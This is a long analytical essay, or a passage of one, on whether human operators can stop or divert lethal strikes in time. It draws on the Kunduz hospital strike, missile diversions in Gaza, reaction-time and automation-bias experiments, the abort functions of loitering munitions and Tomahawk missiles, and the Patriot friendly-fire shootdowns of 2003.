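An AC-130U gunship circles its target and fires from guns mounted in its side. Its crew can stop firing between shells, so its attack is much easier to stop than a bomb in flight. In the early hours of 3 October 2015, one of these aircraft fired 211 rounds at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, belonging to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The attack killed 42 people, including 14 hospital staff, according to MSF (2016).

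The crew had meant to support Afghan troops by attacking a compound about 400 metres away. A US special forces commander had asked for the strike, but neither he nor the controller who spoke to the aircraft could see the target. They relied on an Afghan description that also fit the hospital. US Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) describes what happened next.

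| Local time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:07 | Crew radios the target's coordinates to its headquarters, where nobody plots them |
| 02:08 | Crew opens fire |
| By 02:19 | The charity's country representative phones a member of the special operations staff, who alerts their operations centre |
| 02:33 | He tells the operations centre that the aircraft is hitting the hospital |
| 02:37 | Crew fires its last round at the hospital |
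| 02:38 | The controller on the ground tells the crew to cease fire |

If the crew fired at a steady rate, more than half the rounds came after the phone call. Other accounts describe a longer attack. MSF (2015) used staff debriefings and phone records to estimate that it lasted about an hour. The UN mission in Afghanistan said the firing continued for 30 minutes after MSF first raised the alarm.

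At first the staff did not know who was attacking the hospital, according to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* by CENTCOM, the US military's regional command. There was fighting all over the city. A communications system on the gunship had also failed on the way to Kunduz, so headquarters did not receive some critical information from the aircraft. But the radio still worked, and the operations centre used it to ask the crew for the coordinates of its target, which the crew supplied.

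Two minutes later the operations centre asked whether the crew's fire was affecting the trauma centre to the south, evidently picturing the gunship attacking something north of the hospital. The crew said it was not, and that all its fire was landing in and around a T-shaped building. The crew was right about where its fire was landing, but the T-shaped building was the hospital. The operations centre then asked whether anyone had been firing at friendly forces from there, and the crew answered that the controller had described the position as Taliban-controlled.

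The man who had taken the charity's call phoned back to check the hospital's coordinates and confirmed them at 02:33. The operations centre staff then phoned the special forces commander on the ground instead of ordering the crew to stop themselves, and his controller passed the order on. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that headquarters took 17 minutes to realise the mistake, by which time the gunship had stopped firing (The Washington Times, 2015). His own investigators' timetable, however, shows that the staff knew four minutes before the last round was fired.

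The order to cease fire came a minute after that round, so strictly speaking it did not end the attack, but it did prevent one more hit. A shell was still in an overheated gun, and the crew had received permission to fire it at the same target. When they then heard the call to cease fire, they fired it into an open field more than two kilometres away.

The staff chose to check the charity's claim before interrupting the attack. They could have told the crew to hold fire at 02:20, compared coordinates, and resumed the attack a few minutes later if the hospital had been mistaken. US doctrine for close air support lets anyone who thinks an abort is necessary call one. A pause would not have harmed the Afghan troops either. They were about nine kilometres from the compound and nobody was shooting at them, although the special forces commander believed the enemy had pinned them down near it.

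Existing technology could have prevented this attack. The US military's list of protected sites gave the hospital's correct location, and headquarters had emailed it to the crew that evening, but the email never arrived. A computer on the aircraft with an up-to-date copy of the list could have compared the hospital's coordinates with the target's before the first shot. It would not have helped if the hospital had opened the day before and was not yet on the list.

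### Missiles steered away

On 6 September 2026 Israeli forces released a munition at a member of Hamas's military wing in Gaza, then noticed a group of civilians near him. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said they could not abort the munition after release, so they diverted it (Fabian, 2026, *IDF says it diverted munitions in mid-air during Gaza strike*). The operators could still choose where it exploded but could not prevent the explosion.

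The munition hit a building to one side. According to Arutz Sheva's *רגע לפני הפגיעה במחבל*, it is not known whether civilians were inside. The operators may have spared people they could see but harmed people they couldn't, much as the planners who bombed Salah Shehadeh's house overlooked the families in the huts beside it. The gunship crew at Kunduz had an open field within reach, but in a crowded city there may be nowhere safe to send a munition, and an operator with a few seconds left cannot search for a place. Crews therefore have good reason to choose one before launch, as US crews can in the "post-launch abort" entry of an attack briefing.

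The operators in Gaza also had a view wide enough to include the approaching group. The crew member at Grdelica had a picture too, but was concentrating on one point of the bridge. A working link could not have helped him until he saw the train, and by Clark's account it was too late to use the link by then.

In the Gaza case, someone watching the same picture also had the authority to divert the munition. The crew at Kunduz could see the building they were firing at but did not know what it was. The staff who identified it could not see that the crew was firing at it, and it took a chain of phone calls and radio messages to put the two facts together.

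According to TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact* (2014), the IDF published a video in July 2014 in which operators appear to steer a missile away because civilians have entered the area. "Okay, we will wait for the last second," someone says on the recording. Waiting gives the civilians time to leave so the strike can go ahead without harming them, but it is safe only if the operator knows exactly when the missile will stop responding to commands.

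Israel Hayom's *Israel did everything possible to avoid civilian casualties in Gaza* (2021) reported that during that year's fighting in Gaza, the IDF diverted five of its most valuable missiles after firing them because it had learned that there might be no combatants at the target. The IDF gave up the missiles because of doubt about the target itself, without waiting for proof.

These cases show that crews can divert a weapon in flight, but not how often they do it. The army being judged also chose the evidence. Ynet's *IDF releases footage* names the IDF Spokesperson as the source of the 2026 video, and the IDF also released the 2014 video. A spokesperson has good reason to publish diversions that worked, but not diversions that came too late or strikes in which an operator saw civilians and let the missile continue. Fabian notes alongside the 2026 footage that many Israeli strikes in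 Gaza have killed civilians. To estimate how often operators divert a missile when they should, an outsider would need video of every strike in which civilians came into view after release.

In 2021, a missile from an Iron Dome battery misidentified an Israeli F-15 as a target and flew towards it. The crew on the ground noticed the error and ordered the missile to destroy itself seconds before impact, according to Shoval (2021), in *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict*. Of all these cases, this comes closest to a person vetoing a machine's choice of target, and the veto worked under combat conditions. The crew had some advantages over the operators in Gaza. They could destroy the interceptor in the air without needing an empty building or field for it to hit, though its fragments still had to land somewhere. They also didn't have to weigh the pilot's life against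 the value of the target, since the F-15 was on their own side.

As with most of the planned strikes, people stopped or diverted these weapons because they learned something new or doubted the facts they had. Nobody is known to have spared a target out of mercy. The Hamas member targeted in September 2026 escaped the munition because other people had walked up near him.

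## Experiments on whether people can stop in time

Experimenters can change one factor at a time, such as the speed of the bomb or the crew's workload. An inquiry into a real attack can establish when a crew member saw a train or a child, but nobody can rerun the attack with one of those factors changed. Experimenters can also separate the ability to stop (a person who tries to halt an action succeeds) from the disposition to stop (a person with a reason to halt it tries), which are mixed together in real attacks.

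### The fastest a person can stop

The stop-signal task measures the simplest form of stopping. A participant sees an arrow on a screen and presses the left or right key to match it, as fast as possible. On about a quarter of the trials, a cross replaces the arrow a fraction of a second later, and the participant must not press. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) explains how to run the task and calculate stopping time from it.

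Researchers have to infer the stopping time, because a person who stops successfully does nothing that a clock could record. They picture a race between two processes, one leading to the key press and the other to stopping. The arrow starts the first and the cross starts the second, and whichever finishes first decides what the participant does. After each successful stop, the computer delays the next cross by a further 50 milliseconds, which makes stopping harder. After each failure it shows the next cross 50 milliseconds sooner. It eventually settles on a delay at which the participant stops about half the time. At that delay the two processes finish at about the same moment, so

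*stopping time ≈ typical time to press the key − delay before the cross*

If a participant typically presses after 450 milliseconds and stops half the time when the cross appears at 250 milliseconds, her stopping time is about 200 milliseconds.

Part of the measured stopping time comes from the hand's movement. *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* estimates from muscle recordings and brain stimulation that the brain suppresses a movement about 140 milliseconds after the signal to stop. Stopping times measured from key presses are longer, probably because people can't interrupt the last stage of a press.

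In the stop-signal task, the arrow tells people when to act, but in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015), they chose the moment themselves. Ten people each played against a computer, winning a point if they pressed a button on the floor while a light was green and losing one if they pressed it after the light had turned red. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain activity that builds up before a voluntary movement, sometimes for more than a second. The computer was trained to detect this activity and turn the light red when it predicted a press. People pressed the button before the light turned red in about two-thirds of trials when the light changed at random, but in only about one-third when the computer was predicting their movements.

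In *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, the same research group reports that people could cancel without any visible movement if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the calf muscle became active. If it turned red later, they could not help starting to move, but they could sometimes still pull back before the foot pressed the button. The point of no return therefore applies to starting a movement, not to completing it. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, people also halted movements they had begun, as long as the force on a sensor had not crossed a threshold. *Probing for Intentions* cites a different method that puts the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the action.

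These experiments support the claim that people are physically able to cancel at the last moment. Stopping a key press takes 200 milliseconds, which is a fortieth of the eight seconds that the airman at Grdelica had at most. The delay matters more for a machine gun firing ten rounds a second, which will fire two more in that time. A gunner probably needs longer to stop, because letting go of a trigger is itself a movement.

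Combat poses difficulties that researchers deliberately keep out of the task. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend an easily detected stop signal, so that detection time adds little to the measurement. A surrendering soldier gives no such signal. Participants also know that a cross will appear on a quarter of the trials, and researchers have to discourage them from slowing down to wait for it. Even so, some people press the key when the arrow and the cross appear together, which suggests that the stopping process sometimes never starts. A gunner who rarely has reason to stop may be more prone to this.

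Pressing a floor button to win a point is also very different from deciding to kill someone. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* discusses experiments in which the build-up of brain activity that appears before arbitrary choices seemed to be missing before deliberate ones. The 200-millisecond figure is evidence about the movement that launches a missile, but perhaps not much evidence about the decision to launch it.

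Even a limit this short matters for weapon design. A gun that fired when it detected a soldier's brain preparing to pull the trigger would save a fraction of a second, but the soldier would lose the chance to cancel the shot. The Berlin group advises against triggering any critical action this way. A device could in principle block the shot instead if it detected that the soldier was trying to abort.

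### One operator and sixteen missiles

An operator can send a missile an abort command with one small movement, but first has to be paying attention to the right missile. A simulation tested how many Tomahawk cruise missiles one person can manage. Forty-two US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the operators reassigned them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, the operators performed significantly worse on three measures and were less aware of the situation. The researchers concluded that performance drops markedly once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

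It may seem odd that people struggle while they still have 30 per cent of their time free. The reason is that problems do not arrive one after another at convenient intervals. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that anyone predicting how many drones one person can control must allow for the time that drones spend waiting for that person, since such waits could cause the system to fail. A textbook formula for queues shows how fast the waits grow:

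*average wait = time per problem × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)*

The formula assumes that problems arise at random, vary in length and that the operator handles them in order of arrival. The table uses an average of six seconds per problem and applies the resulting waits to the invented 25-second missile from the first section. For an operator with nothing else to do, the latest useful moment was 8 seconds after release.

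| Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention | Latest useful moment for new information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6 s | 2 s after release |
| 70% | 14 s | 6 s before release |
| 90% | 54 s | 46 s before release |

At 70 per cent, the operator can on average no longer cancel the strike in response to anything that happens after release, even though the link works and she reacts as quickly as before. Such waits matter much less for a cruise missile that flies for an hour, except in its final seconds.

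The Navy simulation comes closest of these experiments to a real operation, because sailors did work that their service needs. But they were redirecting missiles to new targets, and nobody measured whether they would notice a child and abort. Choosing a new target takes more thought than aborting, but an urgent new target comes with a request for action, while a child may walk into the picture without anyone pointing her out.

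In a later Navy test, controllers at several headquarters practised redirecting many Tomahawks at once. According to I-Connect007's *US Navy, Raytheon Demonstrate Tomahawk Block IV Cruise Missile*, only one missile was real and computers simulated the rest. Such a test can show that commands get through, but whether a controller has time to reconsider each strike depends on how many missiles the Navy assigns them. Delegating more of the work to the missiles makes it tempting to assign more to each controller.

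### Overruling a machine's identification

An operator with plenty of time may still not stop a strike if a machine has identified the target as an enemy. In the most relevant recent experiment, in May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each of ten pictures, with these features partly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had been to university.

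In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9 per cent of the time and members of the public 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. For rounds in which it was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

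Even these figures probably understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who had already chosen the wrong one agreed with the AI and had no right answer to change. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the real rounds were about as accurate, cadets switched in roughly 8.3 ÷ 0.77 = 11 per cent of the cases in which wrong advice contradicted them, and the public in 18.2 ÷ 0.52 = 35 per cent.

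The cadets did better, but military training may not be the reason. They had volunteered for the test and took it three years later, when people had more experience of AI. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they could not adjust for the year. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, which is sensible if the description is true. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

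Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* reports an experiment on 9,000 adult members of the public. It found that reliance on automated advice does not simply rise or fall with knowledge of AI, and that people who know a little can be more prone to over-reliance than people who know more. This is a reason for armies to provide more than a short introductory course.

These results are encouraging for weapons that need an operator's consent to strike, but less informative about weapons that strike unless a supervisor vetoes. After each recommendation, the cadets were asked whether to keep or change their answer. A supervisor watching an autonomous weapon may get no such prompt and has to interrupt on her own initiative. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether people fail to act when nothing prompts them.

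Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference to AI advice. They ran one experiment with 135 people at a university and another with 423 people online. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

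When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in cases of disagreement fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Whether the robot looked human made little difference.

The participants' real mistake was to think the robot was good at the task. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Suppose it had been right 80 per cent of the time. A person who is right 65 per cent of the time and meets such a robot's disagreement is still right with a probability of only

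*(0.65 × 0.2) ÷ (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8) ≈ 32 per cent*

so she should change her answer. But she never learned whether any of her earlier answers had been correct, so she had no good way to find out that the robot was guessing. West Point's cadets could look at the aircraft again and check its wings against a guide. Holbrook's participants could only consult their memory. An operator who sees a symbol on a map and no video is closer to their position, and giving her a veto will not help much if she has nothing of her own to set against the machine's claim.

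When the robot disagreed, people who had first seen an enemy changed their minds more readily than people who had first seen civilians, so it was easier to talk them out of killing than into it. A machine that objected to a commander's choice of target might therefore save lives. A machine that wrongly agrees with her is more worrying. When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time and their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

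Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military target identification, and that others should repeat the work with trained people. Reports disagree about how long officers in real wars spend checking targets that a machine suggests. The experiment is good evidence that uncertain people will abandon a correct judgement because a machine contradicts it, but it does little to show how often a trained officer would.

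People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training sailors to distrust machines would not have prevented this error.

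The experiments above concern judgments of fact, whereas *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, examined moral judgments. Participants weighed saving more lives against moral principles, and several doubted that a computer could help with that. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Nobody who received the robot's advice mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own. This is weak evidence that they judged for themselves, since people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it. Still, an operator who would accept a machine's identification of a man as an enemy might not accept its judgment that he should be killed.

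### Pressing on

To cancel a strike, a person has to notice a reason to stop, decide to act on it and carry out the decision in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator notices 60 per cent of the reasons to stop, decides to act on 70 per cent of those and is quick enough 98 per cent of the time. She would cancel 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.98 = 41 per cent of the strikes she should, and perfect reflexes would raise that only to 42 per cent. Stop-signal experiments measure speed in people who have already agreed to stop. Speed needs improving less than the other two steps, unless the operator is overloaded or the weapon is very close to its target.

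People can fail to stop because of what aviation researchers call plan continuation, the tendency to press on with a plan while evidence against it builds up. In a typical case, a crew is descending towards a runway as a storm approaches. Landing seems sensible at first because the storm is still some way off. The weather then worsens in small steps, while the crew gets busier as it descends. The pilots know that turning away would use more fuel and cause a delay, whereas they may still land safely if they continue. By the time the danger is obvious, they may be too low to escape it.

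Part of the problem is that operators can fail to add up weak evidence. Suppose an operator is 90 per cent sure that a truck is military. She then receives four vague reports, each twice as likely if the truck is civilian as if it is military. If she combines them correctly, her confidence falls to 82, 69, 53 and finally 36 per cent, at which point the attack would fail even Norway's test that a target be more likely military than not. But if she compares each report with her original belief and then forgets the report, her confidence never drops below 82 per cent. It would be unreasonable for her to ignore all four reports, even if she could explain away each one separately.

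In the laboratory tasks, the red light and the cross are unmistakable, and the robot's disagreement comes when the participant has to answer again anyway. But an operator carrying out a strike may never reach a point that calls for a decision. The airman with the second bomb at Grdelica and the operators in Kabul had time to stop, but they were still following the original plan.

Airlines try to create such a moment. They set a height by which an aircraft must be lined up with the runway and flying at the right speed, and a crew that has not met these conditions by then is supposed to climb away. The crew needs a justification to continue, so the rule works something like a requirement for consent instead of a power of veto. It can work only if pilots obey it, and a crew intent on landing can find reasons to ignore the limit, just as it can find reasons to ignore a storm.

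An autonomous weapon might be better than people at abandoning a bad plan, because it would not be reluctant to waste a long flight and a program could add up vague reports without losing the earlier ones. But its supervisor could still let the attack continue, trusting that a weapon that had not broken off must have found a proper target.

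## Which weapons and targeting systems in use can be stopped

An operator may be able to divert a weapon or break off its attack if it has a communications link, but nobody can reach a weapon without one. The crew of a gun or missile battery can switch it off on site. Outsiders learn about these functions mainly from makers' brochures and military fact pages. These are good evidence that a function exists, because a buyer would soon find out if it didn't, but poor evidence of how often it works in combat.

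### Weapons that nobody can call back

Stonefish-class sea mines use acoustic, magnetic and pressure sensors to detect ships. Saxon (2016) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that such a mine explodes once it has classified a passing ship as genuine, hostile and within range of the blast. The sailors who laid the mine have no part in that classification and may be a thousand miles away.

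The Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, is the usual example of a flying weapon that cannot be recalled after launch. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, describes it as "fully autonomous and independent" and as a fire-and-forget weapon, and lists no abort function. The company's brochure for a related munition, printed in the same month, prominently advertises one, so the omission is probably not an oversight. Saxon writes that the last human decision comes at launch, and CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, says the Harpy can then search for up to nine hours.

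A Harpy's nine hours leave far more time for the facts to change than the invented missile's 25 seconds. If the maker is right that a Harpy breaks off when a radar stops transmitting, the radar's crew can save themselves during that time by switching it off, but the commander who ordered the attack cannot stop it.

It is less certain that armies use the Harpy this way. In 2015 the company told Saxon by email that a person takes part in acquiring every target and that no current system has the loitering mode. But its promotional material at the time described Harpies that loitered for hours and attacked radars autonomously. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study of 24 such weapons, Bode and Watts (2023) consider it unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

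Many weapons that are not autonomous cannot be recalled after launch, such as the intercontinental ballistic missiles in O'Connell's argument. The same is generally true of homing missiles such as the AIM-120, which a fighter pilot fires at another aircraft and which then steers by its own radar. Lipton (2023), in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, quotes the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, who compares such a missile to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect", though a dog's handler, unlike the pilot, can often call off the attack.

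Saxon therefore objects to proposals that would require soldiers to be able to suspend every attack. Such a rule would outlaw artillery, rockets and any missile that nobody can reprogram in flight. He cites Mark Roorda, who has studied NATO's targeting process and thinks the decision to fire is usually the irreversible moment. Treating that decision as final matters little to a commander when a shell lands within a minute, but a great deal when a weapon searches for nine hours.

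### Weapons that take orders in flight

The Harop, from the same manufacturer as the Harpy, can also stay in the air for nine hours, but it searches with a camera and has a link to a control station. According to Israel Aerospace Industries' *HAROP* (2025), remote operators supervise the munition, which "may be aborted if required". The company says on another page that this function is meant to avoid collateral damage.

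The Switchblade 600 is a US munition that soldiers can carry and launch from a tube. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025), the datasheet for its newest version, lists a "wave-off" function, which breaks off an attack, and the ability to attack again afterwards. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600* states that operators can abort "at any time", while Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* relays the company's narrower claim that they can cancel "within seconds of impact". The narrower claim is easier to believe because the munition needs some distance to turn. At its listed top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, it covers about 51 metres a second, so two seconds before impact it is about 100 metres from the target. The datasheet doesn't give the number of seconds it needs to turn, which is the steering cut-off in the timing formula.

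Being able to attack again matters as much as being able to break off. An operator who is unsure about a truck can call the munition off, look again and send it back a minute later if the truck proves to be military. A mistaken cancellation then uses up only a minute of battery life, provided the truck is still there. MacIntosh's argument suggested weighing good stops against bad ones, and a weapon that can attack again makes the bad ones less harmful.

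Controllers can also redirect later Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a page from the US Navy's aviation command, the Block IV version entered service in 2004 with a two-way satellite link. Controllers can switch the missile to any of 15 preloaded alternate targets, send it to any other GPS coordinates, or have it circle over an area. *Modern, mature, powerful*, from the manufacturer RTX, adds that it can circle for hours. In a 2015 Navy test, a missile took a photograph, sent it to headquarters and circled while it waited for instructions. Controllers in Bahrain then gave it a new aim point on a Navy range, I-Connect007 reported.

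None of these accounts describes a command that simply aborts the mission. A controller would presumably cancel a strike by redirecting the missile to coordinates in the sea or empty desert, much as the IDF steered its munition to one side in Gaza.

The missiles that Clinton's advisers considered using against bin Laden in December 1998 predated this link, so the advisers had to settle their doubts before launch. With a Block IV missile, they could have fired, kept watching, and diverted it if they had learned in time that he had left his room. They might also have fired more readily because they expected a chance to reconsider, even though that chance might not have come.

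Counting the weapons that have an abort function would mostly show that people can cancel strikes they have not delegated. Bode and Watts found that makers advertise most loitering munitions as requiring an operator to authorise each strike, and as giving that operator a communications link and an abort function. Bode and Watts do not think these weapons fit neatly among autonomous ones, because a person authorises the use of force. The operator can stop the weapon because she is already steering it or approving its target.

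The Mini Harpy could be the exception to the claim that nobody can cancel a delegated strike. Israel Aerospace Industries offers it with either a person in the loop or "fully autonomous" operation, and lists the ability to abort and re-attack. Janes quotes the company as promising operators control "up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". If that promise covers the autonomous mode, the claim is false, but the company lists the mode and the abort function without saying whether they work together.

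Inconsistent use of the term "loitering munition" adds to the confusion. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* reports that Scharre defines loitering munitions as weapons that search, decide and attack with no human able to intervene. That definition fits the Harpy but excludes the Harop and the Switchblade, which their makers sell as loitering munitions.

| Weapon | Who or what picks the target | What a person can do after launch |
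| --- | --- | --- |
| Stonefish sea mine | The mine | Nothing |
| Harpy | The munition | Nothing, judging by the maker's brochure |
| Ballistic missile | People | Nothing |
| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | The pilot | Generally nothing |
| Harop | Operators, with help from its seeker | Abort |
| Switchblade 600 | An operator | Break off until the last seconds, then attack again |
| Mini Harpy | Operators or the munition, depending on the mode | Abort and attack again, at least with a person in the loop |
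| Tomahawk Block IV | People | Divert it or keep it circling |

### A ten-second dive, and five at once

Suppose a loitering munition chooses its own targets and has a working abort function. It recognises a military truck, alerts its supervisor and immediately begins a ten-second dive. With the invented missile's figures, stopping it takes 17 seconds: 10 for the supervisor to notice and decide, 2 for the link and 5 for the steering cut-off. That is seven seconds longer than the dive, so she cannot stop the munition in response to anything that happens during it.

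An earlier warning would help her more than a shorter steering cut-off. If the maker reduced the cut-off from 5 seconds to 2, she would still be 4 seconds too slow. If the munition instead signals its target 20 seconds before diving, impact comes 30 seconds after the signal, which leaves 13 seconds (30 − 17) in which new facts can still save someone. That window closes 7 seconds before the dive begins, so she could not save a child who runs up to the truck as the munition starts to dive.

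Now suppose five munitions report five different targets at the same moment. The supervisor has 30 − 5 − 2 = 23 seconds before her last order must go out. At 10 seconds per check, she can review only two targets. If the munitions attack unless she vetoes, the other three will hit trucks that no one has checked. If they need her consent, those three will keep circling.

A single order could stop all five munitions. This is quick because she needs only one reason to stop and doesn't have to match it to a particular munition, but it also cancels strikes that should go ahead. If the munitions can attack again, she might check two targets, wave off the other three munitions in her last 3 seconds, and then have those three return one at a time. She would need permission to wave them off without explaining what was wrong with the three trucks, since she wouldn't know whether anything was.

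To review all five herself, she would need 5 × 10 + 7 = 57 seconds before impact, so the warning would have to come 47 seconds before the dive. At the Switchblade's listed loitering speed of 113 kilometres an hour, each munition would fly about a kilometre and a half in that time, and it can stay in the air for more than 50 minutes. The delay matters little if the trucks are parked, but a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour would travel nearly 800 metres and might reach a village. An army could instead use three supervisors, who could share the five checks within the original 23 seconds.

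By the same arithmetic, one person could not check a swarm in time. Checking thirty munitions that commit together would take 307 seconds, or just over five minutes. Saxon describes LOCUST, a US Navy project for swarming drones, whose officials promised that a human would always monitor the mission and be able to take control. With that many drones, the promise could plausibly mean that someone can call off the whole attack, but hardly that someone can reconsider each target.

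### Guns and missile batteries with a crew

Defensive weapons have operators beside them with a switch, but a threat may arrive before anyone can use it sensibly. The Phalanx, a gun that protects ships against incoming missiles and aircraft, automatically searches for threats, evaluates them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, according to a US Navy description that Saxon quotes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot as weapons that can, under defined conditions, fire without a person triggering each shot.

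A supervisor who wants to override the Phalanx has to do so early. A hypothetical missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 3 kilometres away arrives in 10 seconds, the same time the supervisor described above needs to notice and decide. If she uses all of it to reconsider, the missile hits the ship. She therefore has to decide beforehand when to leave the gun in automatic mode, and whether to switch it out of that mode before a friendly helicopter lands.

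The Patriot, a ground-based battery that shoots down missiles and aircraft, gives its crew more time. The psychologist John Hawley, who began working with the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its semi-automatic and automatic modes in a 2017 essay published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and official inquiries examined why the crews had not held fire.

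On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the inquiry summary in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado appeared on the crew's radar as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an automatic query asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly (IFF) and got no answer. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

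The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, much longer than the 10 seconds allowed for noticing and deciding in the invented examples. By the British account, they launched the missile themselves, so they did not need to override anything. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting must have looked more dangerous than firing.

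The inquiry found several reasons why they had trusted the symbol. Programmers had based the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met the criteria. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot fire had also practised mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and so had lost the habit of keeping track of everything else in the air.

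The crew also had little information of their own to check the computer's against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The crew's equipment was missing one of the two sets of identification (IFF) codes. A power fault probably stopped the Tornado from replying to the other set. The cockpit gave no warning of this, so the pilots could not have known to follow their procedures for flying without IFF.

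The American investigation also blamed the IFF failure. It concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, had followed procedures and rules of engagement, and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is more worrying than negligence, because it means that a crew following its training would shoot down another Tornado in the same circumstances.

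On 25 March a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar after the battery had targeted his aircraft. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot (FlightGlobal gives both dates). Less is public about the F/A-18 shootdown. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, published a short summary and kept the full report classified. From the summary, the system appears to have mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

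Patriot crews rarely saw a real enemy, according to the task force's figures. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook even one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a threat, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so about 31 per cent of its alarms (4 ÷ 13) would be false. The batteries actually fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. Two out of eleven is 18 per cent, the rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives for engagements that hit the crews' own side.

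A Defense Science Board task force described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and thought such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. The protocol was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The task force wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

More control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado. The crew that fired could already have held fire, and a cancel button would not have corrected the false symbol on their screen. A reason to doubt the symbol would have helped more. In the experiments on deference, people also struggled most when they had nothing to check the machine's answer against. The senior British officer who reviewed the inquiry asked for every aircraft to test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning whenever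 it failed. By contrast, the Iron Dome crew that destroyed its own interceptor in 2021 had noticed the error.

### Jamming

The Patriot crew lacked communications because their equipment was still in transit. In other cases an enemy cuts communications deliberately. Jamming a weapon's control link blocks its operator's commands, while jamming satellite navigation keeps the weapon from determining its position. A weapon that resists one kind of jamming may still be vulnerable to the other. Israel Aerospace Industries, for instance, advertises the Harop as immune to jamming of satellite navigation. That would keep the munition on course, but it does not guarantee that an abort order gets through.

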